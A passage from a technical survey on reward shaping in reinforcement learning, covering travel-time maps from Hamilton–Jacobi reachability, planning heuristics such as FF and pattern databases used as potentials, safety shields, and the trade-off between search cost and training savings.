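Lee and colleagues solve this with the fast marching method. Like Dijkstra's algorithm, it finalizes the cells in order of travel time, but it estimates each value from the slope of τ. Paths in Dijkstra's algorithm can follow only the connections between cells, so with four directions a diagonal across 10 × 10 cells measures 20 steps instead of 14.1. Fast marching takes on the order of N log N operations for N cells and needs to run only once per training scene.

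They use the map to set a target velocity at each point and train the policy to follow that velocity, so τ is neither a reward nor a potential here. The drone reached the goal without a collision in 86% of 1,350 simulated trials across 11 environments. A version trained without the map often ran out of time in hollows that it could escape only by flying away from the goal.

The map doesn't include the drone's heading, so the fastest direction may lie outside the camera's view. Lee and colleagues therefore added a training term that turns the drone towards its direction of travel. They didn't test the map without this term because they expected unsafe behaviour. A travel-time function that included heading could account for the time needed to turn, but it would need another dimension in the grid.

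### The limit at five or six variables

Every extra state variable multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, a table of τ takes 4 megabytes for three variables, 400 megabytes for four, 40 gigabytes for five and 4 terabytes for six.

A designer can use fewer points, but the map soon becomes crude. Bui and colleagues timed a related Hamilton–Jacobi solver on a desktop processor with 16 threads:

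| Variables | Points per variable | Total points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1 million | 0.56 s |
| 4 | 60 | 13 million | 19 s |
| 5 | 40 | 102 million | 7 s |
| 6 | 25 | 244 million | 24 hours |

The run times depend on the vehicle model as well as the number of points, so the run with five variables can be faster than the one with four. With 25 points, neighbouring headings are more than 14 degrees apart. Bui and colleagues consider six variables the practical limit for a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Lyu and Chen put the usual limit for computing travel times at five. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers had used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six variables.

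Faster hardware helps only to a limited extent. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that computes the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure. These states are the continuous counterpart of the unsafe states in a safety game. The solver takes 16 milliseconds on a pursuit problem with four variables when the grid has 31 points per variable, and 0.22 seconds when it has 51. The finer grid has 7.3 times as many points but takes about 14 times as long, partly because it also requires shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen write that the exponential growth remains and "we only move the constants".

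For small models, the program is fast enough that a designer could update the map during training or a mission instead of keeping it fixed. In a simulated wildfire with changing wind, the program took 4 milliseconds each time it recomputed a two-dimensional map for six drones.

A full drone model has 13 variables, so a grid with even 25 points per variable would have about 1.5 × 10^18 points.

### Splitting the model

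One way to shrink the grid is to split the model into parts and solve them separately. A planar quadrotor's horizontal motion depends on its pitch but not its height, and its vertical motion depends on its pitch but not its horizontal position. A designer can therefore solve two smaller models, one with horizontal position and velocity and the other with vertical position and velocity. Both also include the pitch and its rate of change. With 40 points per variable, this replaces a grid of 4.1 billion points with two grids of 2.6 million points each.

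The drawback is that the parts may need different controls. The drone might have to tilt to move sideways quickly but stay upright to climb quickly, and it can't do both at once. The larger of the two travel times is therefore a lower limit on the real one. This estimate can still work as a potential, but it will be too optimistic where the two motions conflict. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) notes that decomposition is exact only when the connections between the parts permit it. It instead replaces the grid with random samples of the vehicle's motion, so memory grows in proportion to the number of variables.

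Hirsch and Herbert (2025), in *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems*, identify a class of systems in which some variables change much faster than others and a smaller model can approximate the original. They demonstrate the reduction on two biological examples. The method helps only when a system's variables change at such different speeds.

### Learning the function instead of tabulating it

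A neural network can also represent the function without a grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network at random states and times to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the computing resources needed then depend mainly on how complicated the function is, and less on the number of variables.

Training such a network can fail, however. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports two difficulties in spacecraft docking, where the vehicle must reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The training signal nearly vanishes far from the boundary between success and failure, and early errors for short time spans carry over into the solution for longer ones.

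Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, reduce this spread by working backwards through short windows of time. They train one network for the last window, correct it with simulated runs, freeze it and use it as the starting point for the window before. For safety problems, the value to learn is

V(s) = min(ℓ(s), max over a of min over w of V(s')),

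where ℓ(s) is the present safety margin, w is the disturbance and s' is the next state. A state is safe if V is positive. This is the backward calculation from the safety game with margins in place of yes-or-no answers. To find good actions without a gradient, the program tries the extreme settings of each control and compares the resulting values of V.

*Computing Potentials for Safe Exploration from Shortest-Path Distances to Goal States* tests its method on two cars that have to pass each other at a bottleneck, a problem with ten variables. The learned policy succeeded in 99.7% of 100,000 runs, compared with less than 4% for two earlier learning methods. For a 13-variable drone that must fly through a gate, a statistical test certified 3.65% of all states as safe. The fraction is small because most random starting states lead to failure whatever the drone does. The two earlier methods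 produced no safe region that passed the test. Training took about an hour.

"Certified" here means that, with very high confidence, at most 1% of the states in the region lead to a violation, whereas a safety game allows none. If a designer uses the network as a shield, each wrongly approved state may cause a crash. *ConDR* (2026) therefore trains its network to overestimate danger, so that the predicted danger zone should cover the true one.

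Networks can learn travel times in a similar way. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) trains a network to predict the distance to a goal. The training requires that, over a short interval, the best available move reduces the predicted distance by exactly the time that passes. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation expresses the same rule for a single moment. If a designer uses such a network as a potential, its errors can slow learning but not change the best policy, so the designer doesn't need the caution that a shield requires.

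## Planning heuristics as potentials in symbolic state spaces

A list of states becomes too large as objects are added, just as a travel-time grid does as variables are added. Suppose a robot arm has to rearrange blocks on a table. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, 5 blocks in 501 and 10 blocks in about 59 million. With 20 blocks there are more than 3 × 10^20 arrangements, so a breadth-first search backwards from the goal would not finish in any practical amount of time.

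The rules of the task are short, however. STRIPS, a planning language from the 1970s, describes a state by the facts that are true in it, such as "A is on B" or "the hand is empty". An action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Unstacking block x from block y looks like this:

- **Preconditions:** x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty.
- **Adds:** the hand holds x, nothing is on y.
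- **Deletes:** x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty.

Four actions cover every blocks problem, namely unstacking, stacking, picking up from the table and putting down on the table. A larger problem only needs a longer list of blocks. Fifty blocks can be arranged in more than 10^68 ways, but 2,651 true-or-false facts can describe any arrangement. PDDL, the format most planning programs read today, includes STRIPS.

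A planner explores such a symbolic state space forwards from the start, generating only the states it reaches. It chooses which ones to explore first using a heuristic h(s), a quick-to-compute estimate of the distance to the goal. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes planners that derive this estimate automatically from the STRIPS description. A designer can use the same estimate as a potential by setting Φ(s) = −h(s).

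### Ignoring what actions delete

Many heuristics come from a simplified task, called the delete relaxation, in which actions never make a true fact false. For example, once the hand has been empty, it counts as empty forever, even while it holds a block. This makes the distance to the goal easier to estimate because the set of true facts can only grow.

Take a tower with C on B and B on A. The goal is the reverse, with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps, because the arm has to lift each block once and set it down once.

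The additive heuristic gives every fact a cost. Facts that are already true cost 0. Any other fact costs 1 for the cheapest action that adds it, plus the costs of all that action's preconditions:

1. Unstacking C costs 1 and clears B.
2. Unstacking B requires B to be clear, so it costs 1 + 1 = 2. It also clears A.
3. Stacking B on C requires the hand to hold B, so it costs 1 + 2 = 3.
4. Picking up A requires A to be clear, so it costs 1 + 2 = 3.
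5. Stacking A on B requires the hand to hold A and B to be clear, so it costs 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

The two goal facts have values of 3 and 5, so the estimate is 8. This is too high because the sum counts unstacking C three times and unstacking B twice.

The FF heuristic, named after the planner that introduced it, starts from the same calculation but counts each action once. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) gives code for it that first computes the additive costs, then traces back from each goal fact and marks the actions needed to reach it. Here it marks five actions, so the estimate is 5, which is too low because the relaxed plan never puts C down.

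Keyder and Geffner (2008) describe a variant that uses the maximum of the preconditions' costs instead of their sum. It never overestimates, but it is less informative. In the example, it gives 4.

The estimates change as follows along the shortest plan, if the FF heuristic settles ties in favour of actions it has already marked:

| Situation | True distance | FF | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 8 |
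| Hand holds C | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| C on the table | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hand holds B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| B on C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hand holds A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the additive heuristic as a potential and no discounting, the agent loses 1 for its first step, although that is the only step it can take. Putting C on the table then earns 4, while putting it back on B earns only 1. The right choice therefore still earns more, even though the potential's values are wrong.

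The FF heuristic can also overestimate. Suppose a robot must light two lamps. It can switch on each lamp separately with two actions, or both together with three actions at the fuse box. The heuristic picks the shortest way to light each lamp and counts four actions, although three are enough. Finding the shortest relaxed plan would avoid this, but Hoffmann (2011) notes in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* that doing so is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

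### Exact distances in a smaller puzzle

A pattern database is a table of exact goal distances in a simplified version of the task that keeps only a few of its variables. The planner computes these distances once, before the main search, by searching backwards from the goal. Distances in task automata are much like these, because the automaton keeps the agent's progress and leaves out its position.

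In the blocks example, a designer could keep only the positions of A and B. The arm can then lift B even though C is on top of it, and the distance in this smaller puzzle is 4. Such an estimate never exceeds the true distance, because every real plan also works in the smaller puzzle.

A pattern database grows quickly with the number of variables it covers. In a problem with 50 blocks, each block has 51 possible positions, since it can be on any of the other 49 blocks, on the table or in the hand. A database for two blocks has 2,601 entries, but one for five has about 345 million. Haslum, Bonet and Geffner (2005), in *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*, call this growth a serious weakness of pattern databases.

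*Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues) cites an earlier proof that a single database of limited size can be arbitrarily far off in all the domains studied. The sum of several databases can be much more accurate. In the example, a database for block A and another for block B each give 2, and adding these values is valid because no action moves both blocks.

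A learning agent with a pattern database needs only a lookup for each new state, whereas one that uses delete relaxation has to repeat the heuristic calculation in every state it enters.

### Discounting the heuristic

*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) uses the additive and FF heuristics as potentials. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. With this reward, the obvious potential, −h(s), is flawed even if the heuristic h is perfect.

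The heuristic counts all steps equally, but the agent discounts later ones. A state h steps from the goal has the value

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(h−1)) = −(1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and h = 100, this is −63.4, whereas the potential would be −100. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent starts from the potential and has to learn the difference, in this case 36.6. Gehring and colleagues therefore apply the same discounting to the heuristic:

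Φ(s) = −h_γ(s), where h_γ = (1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ).

With a perfect heuristic, there is now nothing left to learn. (The paper's printed sum begins one step too late, at γ instead of 1, but the closed formula is right.)

The difference also shows in the rewards for single steps. These are the total rewards, including the −1 per step, for an agent 200 steps from the goal with γ = 0.99:

| Step | Φ = −h | Φ = −h_γ |
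|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 1.99 | 0 |
| No change in distance | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| Away from the goal | 0.01 | −0.27 |

The undiscounted potential gives a small positive reward even for a step in the wrong direction, while the discounted potential penalizes every step that is not towards the goal.

The formula also gives dead ends a finite value. If h is infinite, γ^h is 0 and h_γ is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 with γ = 0.99. This is the total discounted loss of an agent that loses 1 at every step forever, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for dead ends.

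In their experiments, however, Gehring and colleagues set γ to 0.999999. A distance of 100 then becomes 99.995, so discounting barely changes the heuristic. The potential of a dead end becomes −1,000,000, which is finite but as awkward for a neural network as the large number that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used for infinity. At least four of the eight domains in Gehring and colleagues' experiments have no dead ends, because every action can be undone. These experiments therefore test heuristics as potentials, but they hardly test the discounting formula.

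### Results in eight planning domains

The tasks came from eight families of problems, called domains, from the International Planning Competition. They include stacking blocks, moving cars by ferry, carrying balls between rooms and delivering parcels by truck and plane. For each domain and heuristic, Gehring and colleagues trained 20 networks with different random seeds, each for 50,000 steps.

The agent knew the planning model and chose only among actions whose preconditions held. Its network, a Neural Logic Machine, learns a correction to the heuristic. It applies the same weights to every combination of objects, so a network trained on problems with a few blocks can also process problems with more blocks.

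Gehring and colleagues then tested the corrected heuristic in a planner that always explores the state with the lowest estimate. A problem counted as solved if the planner found a plan after evaluating at most 100,000 states. The table gives the number of problems solved in five of the domains, averaged over the 20 networks where training was involved:

| Domain | Problems | Additive | Additive, trained | FF | FF, trained | Trained without shaping |
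|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 250 | 126 | 186.6 | 87 | 104 | 73.1 |
| Ferry | 250 | 138 | 233.9 | 250 | 250 | 40.4 |
| Gripper (balls) | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 47.5 |
| Logistics (parcels) | 250 | 106 | 54.1 | 243 | 79.8 | 0 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 442 | 442 | 442 | 442 | 440.8 | 143.3 |

Training clearly improved the additive heuristic in the blocks and ferry domains. In blocks, the improvement generalised from training problems with 2 to 6 blocks to test problems with 10 to 50. Gehring and colleagues also list parking as an improvement, but the number of problems solved with the additive heuristic rose only from 607 to 619 of 700, with a standard error of 32.4.

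Training made the FF heuristic much worse in logistics, where it solved 243 problems before training and 79.8 after. In the satellite domain, the number solved fell from 222 to 163.2 of 250. Gehring and colleagues used networks with four layers instead of six in only these two domains, to save memory. The smaller networks may not have been able to represent the right correction. The logistics test problems were also much larger than the training problems, with 32 to 96 objects instead of 5 to 13.

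A more direct measure of exploration is how often the agents reached a goal during training. In the blocks domain, they did so on average 362 times without shaping, 527 times with the additive heuristic and 621 times with FF. In logistics, the averages were 93, 502 and 488. Shaping therefore helped the logistics agents find goals, and the trouble probably arose when the planner applied their corrections to larger problems. Shaping failed to increase the number of goals reached only with the additive heuristic in a domain where the agent has to visit places on a grid.

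Other methods can also address rare rewards without shaping. An earlier unshaped method by Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas solved 208 of the same blocks problems, more than the average for either shaped version, but did worse in the other seven domains. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) reports a method that solved 100 blocks problems with plans of about 97 steps on average. It uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did achieve. The paper notes that heuristic shaping could be combined with it.

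Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025), in *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, also train a network to correct an existing heuristic, for tasks in which actions take time. When an episode reaches its step limit, they use the heuristic to estimate the value of the last state, so that the network doesn't learn that no reward can follow it.

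### Dead ends that look close

In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never move again, as *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) illustrates. If the task needs that box elsewhere, delete relaxation detects the dead end, because even when deletions are ignored, the player would have to stand inside the wall to push the box out. Helmert (2019), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the calculation returns infinity once it can add no more facts and still lacks the goal. This proves that the state is a dead end, because any goal that is reachable with deletions is also reachable without them.

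A finite value proves nothing. Suppose a robot in a corridor has enough charge for two moves. The goal is three cells ahead, and a charger that fills the battery for four moves is one cell behind. The robot has to go back first. But using up charge is a deletion, so in the relaxed task the battery never runs down:

| First move | Relaxed distance before | Relaxed distance after | True distance after |
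|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the charger | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Forward | 3 | 2 | infinite |

Without discounting, the potential pays the robot 1 for stranding itself and charges it 1 for going to the charger.

Hoffmann proved that 24 of 30 common benchmark domains contain no such unrecognised dead ends. The other six, including the card game Freecell, do. The FF heuristic misses exactly the same dead ends as the shortest relaxed plan, so a better relaxed plan wouldn't help. The figure of 24 is less reassuring for robots than it sounds, because many benchmarks are puzzles in which the agent can undo its moves, while a real robot can run out of fuel or break things.

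Some heuristics have the opposite flaw. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes one that occasionally gives an infinite value to a state from which the goal is reachable. Because this error is rare, the planner treats states with infinite values as dead ends. If every remaining state looks like a dead end, it checks them with a reliable test. Blocking actions based on this heuristic might cut off the only route to the goal.

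Even a perfect test for dead ends would not be a shield, because dead ends and unsafe states are different things. In planning, a policy is "safe" if it never reaches a dead end (*Learning General Policies From Examples*, 2025). In a safety game, a safe state can be a dead end, like the side room of the car park. A robot can also break a vase on its way to the goal without entering a dead end.

### Functions that descend to the goal

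Some planning researchers look for functions that provably lead to the goal. They too call these functions potentials, but theirs are weighted sums of features of a state and fall towards the goal, so they correspond to −Φ. Seipp and colleagues define two properties. Both concern states that the agent can reach and from which it can still reach the goal, but where it has not yet done so:

- A function is **descending** if every such state has a next state with a lower value.
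- It is **dead-end avoiding** if every next state with a lower value still allows the agent to reach the goal.

An agent that always moves to a state with a lower value then reaches the goal without any search. If the values are whole numbers, each step lowers the value by at least 1, so the number of steps is at most the difference between the starting value and the lowest value. If Φ is minus this function and there is no discounting, some action always gives a positive shaping reward, and no such action leads to a dead end.

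The Spanner domain shows how such a function works. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, so a worker who leaves spanners behind may be unable to finish. In *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Francès, Corrêa and colleagues (2019) define the function as the sum of the number of spanners not yet picked up, the number of loose nuts, the distance to the gate, and twice the number of spanners left behind.

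Suppose the worker stands beside the only spanner, two steps from a gate with one loose nut.

| Situation | Spanners not picked up | Loose nuts | Distance | Left behind, doubled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick up the spanner | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Walk on without it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Without the last term, walking on would also give 3, so this fatal step would look as good as the right one. Francès and colleagues prove that the same formula works for every Spanner problem, with any number of spanners and nuts.

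They also wrote a program that finds such functions automatically. It chooses simple features and weights so that both properties hold in every state of a few small problems. For Spanner this took about three minutes, and they then proved by hand that the result holds for all problems in the domain. The blocks and logistics domains were still too complicated for the program.

A function that only adds up weights for single facts cannot always work. In tasks written in a standard form, an action changes the total by the same amount wherever the agent takes it. Picking up a block from the table and putting it back change the total by opposite amounts, so only one of them can lower it. But some situations require picking the block up and others require putting it back, so the function needs features that combine at least two facts. Dold and Helmert (2024) show in *Higher-Dimensional Potential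 Heuristics* that some tasks need features that combine arbitrarily many facts.

A language model can now write such functions as program code. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a heuristic and checked it on small problems. The function had to offer a move to a lower value, but this requirement applied only to states that an agent could reach by always making such moves. When a check failed, the model received the state where the agent would get stuck and wrote a new version.

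One early version failed when two blocks had to swap places. It gave this state a value of 4, but lifting either block raised the value to 5, because the function detected the conflict between the blocks only once the hand held one of them. The final version detects the conflict from the start and gives the state a value of 6, so lifting a block lowers the value to 5.

The finished functions solved an average of 623.3 of 900 larger test problems when the planner simply moved to states with lower values. The FF heuristic solved 30 this way and 298 with a proper search. An agent that followed an FF potential greedily would therefore get stuck in most of these problems and have to learn to overcome the potential's flaws.

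Only one of 2,700 test runs failed because the function stopped descending, and the other failures hit the time limit. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because Pereira and colleagues checked the property only on the training problems and counted a check as passed if it exceeded 30 seconds without finding a fault.

The guarantee holds only if the agent always moves to lower values, but a learning agent also explores other actions. In the Spanner example, one random step forward is enough to leave the spanner behind. A designer could block every action that doesn't lower the value to avoid dead ends. However, the agent could then learn only which of the remaining actions to choose, and the best plan might need a blocked one.

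### Planning models that also restrict actions

*Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) uses one PDDL model both to reward the agent and to limit its actions. The program computes rewards from the model's goals and uses its preconditions to remove actions that are unavailable in the current state. This keeps the agent from wasting attempts on those actions, but it does not stop harmful ones unless the designer writes the safety rule into the preconditions.

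*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a behaviour tree, a structure that selects which part of a task is active. Each leaf is a small reward machine with its own list of permitted actions. At every step, the program adds up the rewards of the active leaves and applies the last active leaf's list. The definition allows any rewards, so the shaping theorem applies only if the designer derives them from a potential.

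A planner can also evaluate individual steps exactly. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes a program that checks after each step whether an optimal plan still exists. It labels the step as optimal, suboptimal, a dead end or impossible, and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. This avoids the errors caused by delete relaxation, but every label requires a full search, which is feasible only for problems that the planner can solve.

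Delete relaxation can lose a safety rule, depending on how the rule is encoded. The rule that a car must not drive until the gate is open becomes a precondition of driving, so the relaxed plan has to open the gate and the potential rewards the agent for doing so. Other rules withdraw a permission. In den Hengst's banking task, disclosing the customer's profile forbids recommendations until the customer has verified the profile. In STRIPS, disclosing the profile would delete the fact "may recommend", but the relaxation ignores this deletion. A relaxed plan could therefore disclose the profile and immediately recommend a product, and the potential would give no bonus for having the profile verified. The shield would still block the early recommendation, but the agent would have to discover the missing step without guidance from the potential.

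## The cost of the search against the cost of learning

Before training an agent with a shortest-path potential, someone has to write the model, and a program has to find the safe states and compute the distances. In return, the agent should need fewer training steps. Hardly any paper reports the modeling effort, the computation and the training steps together, so part of the comparison has to come from counting operations.

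### What the search has to do

A backward breadth-first search numbers each state once and looks at each transition once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of states |S| plus the number of transitions |T|, or O(|S| + |T|).

Solving a safety game also takes time linear in the size of the graph, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A program that rechecks every position in every round, as a person might in the Nim example, does far more work. The faster method keeps a counter for each agent position, starting at the number of moves available there. Whenever the program adds a position to the bad set, it checks each move that leads there. If the move comes from an opponent position, the program adds that position to the set immediately. If it comes from an agent position, the program lowers that position's counter by one and adds the position when the counter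 reaches zero. The program checks each move only once. The same method computes worst-case distances, also in linear time.

The calculation takes more computing time when it involves probabilities. The time needed to find the risk of a violation within h steps grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and h. Without a limit on the number of steps, linear programming can find the lowest possible risk in polynomial time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider that inefficient in practice and use value iteration instead.

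An invented game with 100,000 states and 40 actions in each state has 4 million transitions if every action has one outcome. This example assumes that a program handles 10 million states or transitions per second.

| Calculation | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, one backward search | 4.1 million | 0.4 s |
| Safe states, with counters | 4.1 million | 0.4 s |
| Safe states, rechecking every move in 200 rounds | 800 million | 80 s |
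| Risk of a violation within 20 steps | 80 million | 8 s |

The times would roughly triple if each action had three possible outcomes. Memory isn't an obstacle either, since 4 million transitions at four bytes each take 16 megabytes.

### A break-even condition

Let D be the time needed to compute the distances, and t the time for one training step. The agent needs N₀ training steps without the potential and N₁ with it, and k training runs share the same distances. The potential saves time if

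D < k · (N₀ − N₁) · t.

The left side includes only what the potential adds, because a shielded agent needs the model and the safe states anyway. Without a shield, the left side must also include the time spent writing the model.

In the invented game, D is 0.4 seconds. What this is worth in training steps depends on the learner:

- A neural network that needs a millisecond per step has to save 400 steps. Den Hengst's chatbots trained for 30,000 dialogues of roughly ten turns, so this would be about 0.13% of their training.
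- A Q-table in fast code may need only a microsecond per step, so the search costs as much as 400,000 steps.
- A physical robot that acts ten times per second has to save four steps.

If the potential slows learning, as it did in some of the earlier experiments, N₀ − N₁ is negative, and using the potential is a net loss even if the search requires no computation.

Den Hengst argues that the calculation happens only once and is "easily dwarfed" by training, because the safety game leaves out everything except safety. This is plausible, but den Hengst gives no timings for the search or the training. The closest published figures are from Alshiekh and colleagues, who computed shields on a desktop computer in 2 seconds for a 9 × 9 grid, 0.6 seconds for a 15 × 9 grid, 2 seconds for the simulated car and less than a second for the water tank. The smaller grid probably took longer because its shield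 also had to enforce a rule about bombs, and the automaton for that rule multiplies the size of the game.

These times are for shields, but a distance search on the same graph has the same linear bound and should take no longer. The other cases add to the picture, though none of them fills in the whole account:

| Case | Model | Search | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank (shield only) | 602 game states | under 1 s | reached the optimal policy much sooner |
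| Chatbot | six rules and an abstraction | no time published | 79% accuracy under the shield, up from 0% |
| Lava maze, 7 × 7 view | read from the simulator | 43 cells in every episode | 93% final success, up from 76% |
| Visiting four places | automaton learned in 163 s | a few automaton states | faster learning |
| Planar quadrotor | six state variables | 90 s | over 90% success with three algorithms |

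No row gives the search time and the training time saved in the same unit, which is what the break-even condition requires.

### Search and learning on the same grids

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) times search and learning on the same problems. Its programs start without a map of the grid. One walks through the whole grid, records every transition and then runs Dijkstra's algorithm. The others use Q-learning with a learning rate of 1, which is suitable because moves always succeed.

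On a representative grid, exploring and searching took 0.0025 seconds. The fastest Q-learner took 0.33 seconds, about 135 times as long, and used 23 times as many actions. This learner always chose the action that looked best, and it never found the correct distances for all states. Among the Q-learners that did so in every run, the fastest chose exploratory moves 90% of the time and took 250 times as long as the search.

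The ratio depends on when timing stops. The greedy Q-learner had the right distance for the start state after 0.17 seconds, about 70 times the search's total. By either measure, learning took far longer than searching the same graph, and a real environment is usually much larger than the safety game. These timings are the best available support for den Hengst's claim, although they come from small grids and tabular learners.

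If the model describes the environment completely, the search has already found the best route and the agent has nothing left to learn. That seems to be the case in den Hengst's grid world, where the abstraction is exact. A potential makes more sense when the model leaves out something that affects the reward, such as how much energy the heater uses in the water tank or which products suit a particular bank customer.

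### How long learning can take without a map

An uninformed learner can do much worse than average times suggest. In a corridor of 20 rooms, where each room has one door leading forward and one leading back to the first room, an agent that gets no reward before the exit has no reason to prefer either door. If it chooses at random, it needs 2²¹ − 2 moves on average to reach the exit, or about 2.1 million, and each additional room roughly doubles that number.

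Researchers had concluded from such cases that Q-learning without prior knowledge takes exponential time. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change in the rewards or the starting values avoids this. If every action gives a reward of −1 and every Q-table entry starts at zero, the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried, as in the car park. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* reaches the same conclusion, with tight bounds for Q-learning.

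With n states and moves that always succeed, the agent then needs at most on the order of n³ steps to reach the goal. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, prove that no algorithm that must discover what its actions do can improve on this order of growth in every state space. In their worst case, each state has one action that leads a step forward and others that lead back to every earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and must walk forward again after each one. This can take (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states.

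In some state spaces, an agent can need fewer steps if it remembers what it has explored. Koenig and Simmons describe one with 101 states in which Q-learning can need 62,475 steps. An agent that records where its actions led and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

A potential is another way to change the starting values, by Wiewiora's equivalence. Suppose the agent in the corridor receives a reward of −1 per move, without discounting, and its potential is the exact distance to the exit. When the agent tries a door that leads back, that door's value drops at once and the agent never takes it again. With a learning rate of 1, the agent reaches the exit after at most 230 moves.

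The potential does not remove the worst case of Koenig and Simmons, however. It reflects how good each state is, but all untried actions in a state still look equal to the agent, so an unlucky agent tries every backward action once and still needs 166,650 steps. A designer with a Q-table can avoid this. The map records where each action leads, so the designer can initialize each entry to minus the distance from the next state to the goal, minus 1 for the move. The agent then walks straight to the goal.

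*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives a newer example of the same point. The learner usually takes the action it rates best and sometimes a random one. If its values start at zero, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with episode length under the original reward, but only polynomially under the shaped one. Zero is a pessimistic starting value for the original reward and an optimistic one for the shaped reward. With other starting values, the shaped task also takes exponentially long, so the paper attributes the benefit to optimism rather than to the random actions. In the break-even condition, N₀ − N₁ can therefore be very large or zero, depending on starting values that the designer may never have considered.

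### When one search is not enough

The condition is easier to meet when several runs share one model. In the chatbot experiment, 30 of the 40 agents used shaping, and they could all have shared one table of distances.

If the map instead changes in every episode, the search must be repeated each time. In the lava maze, each search covers only 43 cells with at most four neighbours each, so it takes fewer than 200 operations. A neural network performs far more than that in even a short episode. In the game with 100,000 states, each search would take 0.4 seconds. An episode of 20 steps at a millisecond each takes 0.02 seconds, so searching would take 20 times as long as training.

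When the goal changes, the shield stays the same, but the distances must be recomputed with a new search. Changing only the start state doesn't require one. Computing the distances to every possible goal in advance would take 100,000 searches, or about 11 hours, and 40 gigabytes to store the results.

If the map changes only after training, the agent may not need new distances everywhere. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in grids of at most 7 × 7 cells and then added obstacles. They used Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns from moves simulated in a model of the environment. When their shield detects that the agent's plan is unsafe within the next N steps, the program copies the Q-values of the nearby states and updates the copy by simulating moves under the shield. It then chooses the next action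 from the copy and leaves the original values unchanged.

Looking one step ahead was enough to get around the new obstacles, with paths about 6% longer than the best ones. With N = 0, the agent got stuck in a loop. Looking further ahead took longer:

| Agent, new obstacles | Path length, relative to the shortest | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained in the new grid | 1.000 | 0.72 s |
| Local update, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.15 s |
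| Local update, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.76 s |

The retrained agent only has to look up its next move, so most of its 0.72 seconds is presumably overhead. If so, the local update adds 0.4 seconds per step with N = 1 and about a second with N = 2. Jin and colleagues call retraining resource-intensive but don't give its duration, so the number of steps after which retraining would have taken less time overall is unknown.

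In the second test, a gate stayed closed until the third time step. The retrained agent had learned to go around the gate, and its paths were 35% longer than necessary on average. The agents with local updates took the detour only while the gate was closed, and their paths were about 5% longer than necessary.

### Computing distances on first visit

For large games, den Hengst suggests computing each state's distance only when the agent first visits that state. Whether this saves anything depends on the direction of the search.

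A forward search starts at the visited state and stops at the nearest goal. It can be short, but a program that starts a new one at every new state searches many of the same states repeatedly. Suppose an agent visits 1,000 of the game's 100,000 states. If every search covers the whole game, the total is about 400 seconds, compared with 0.4 for one backward search. Waiting to search until a state is visited saves time only if the forward searches together cover fewer than 100,000 states, or an average of fewer than 100 each.

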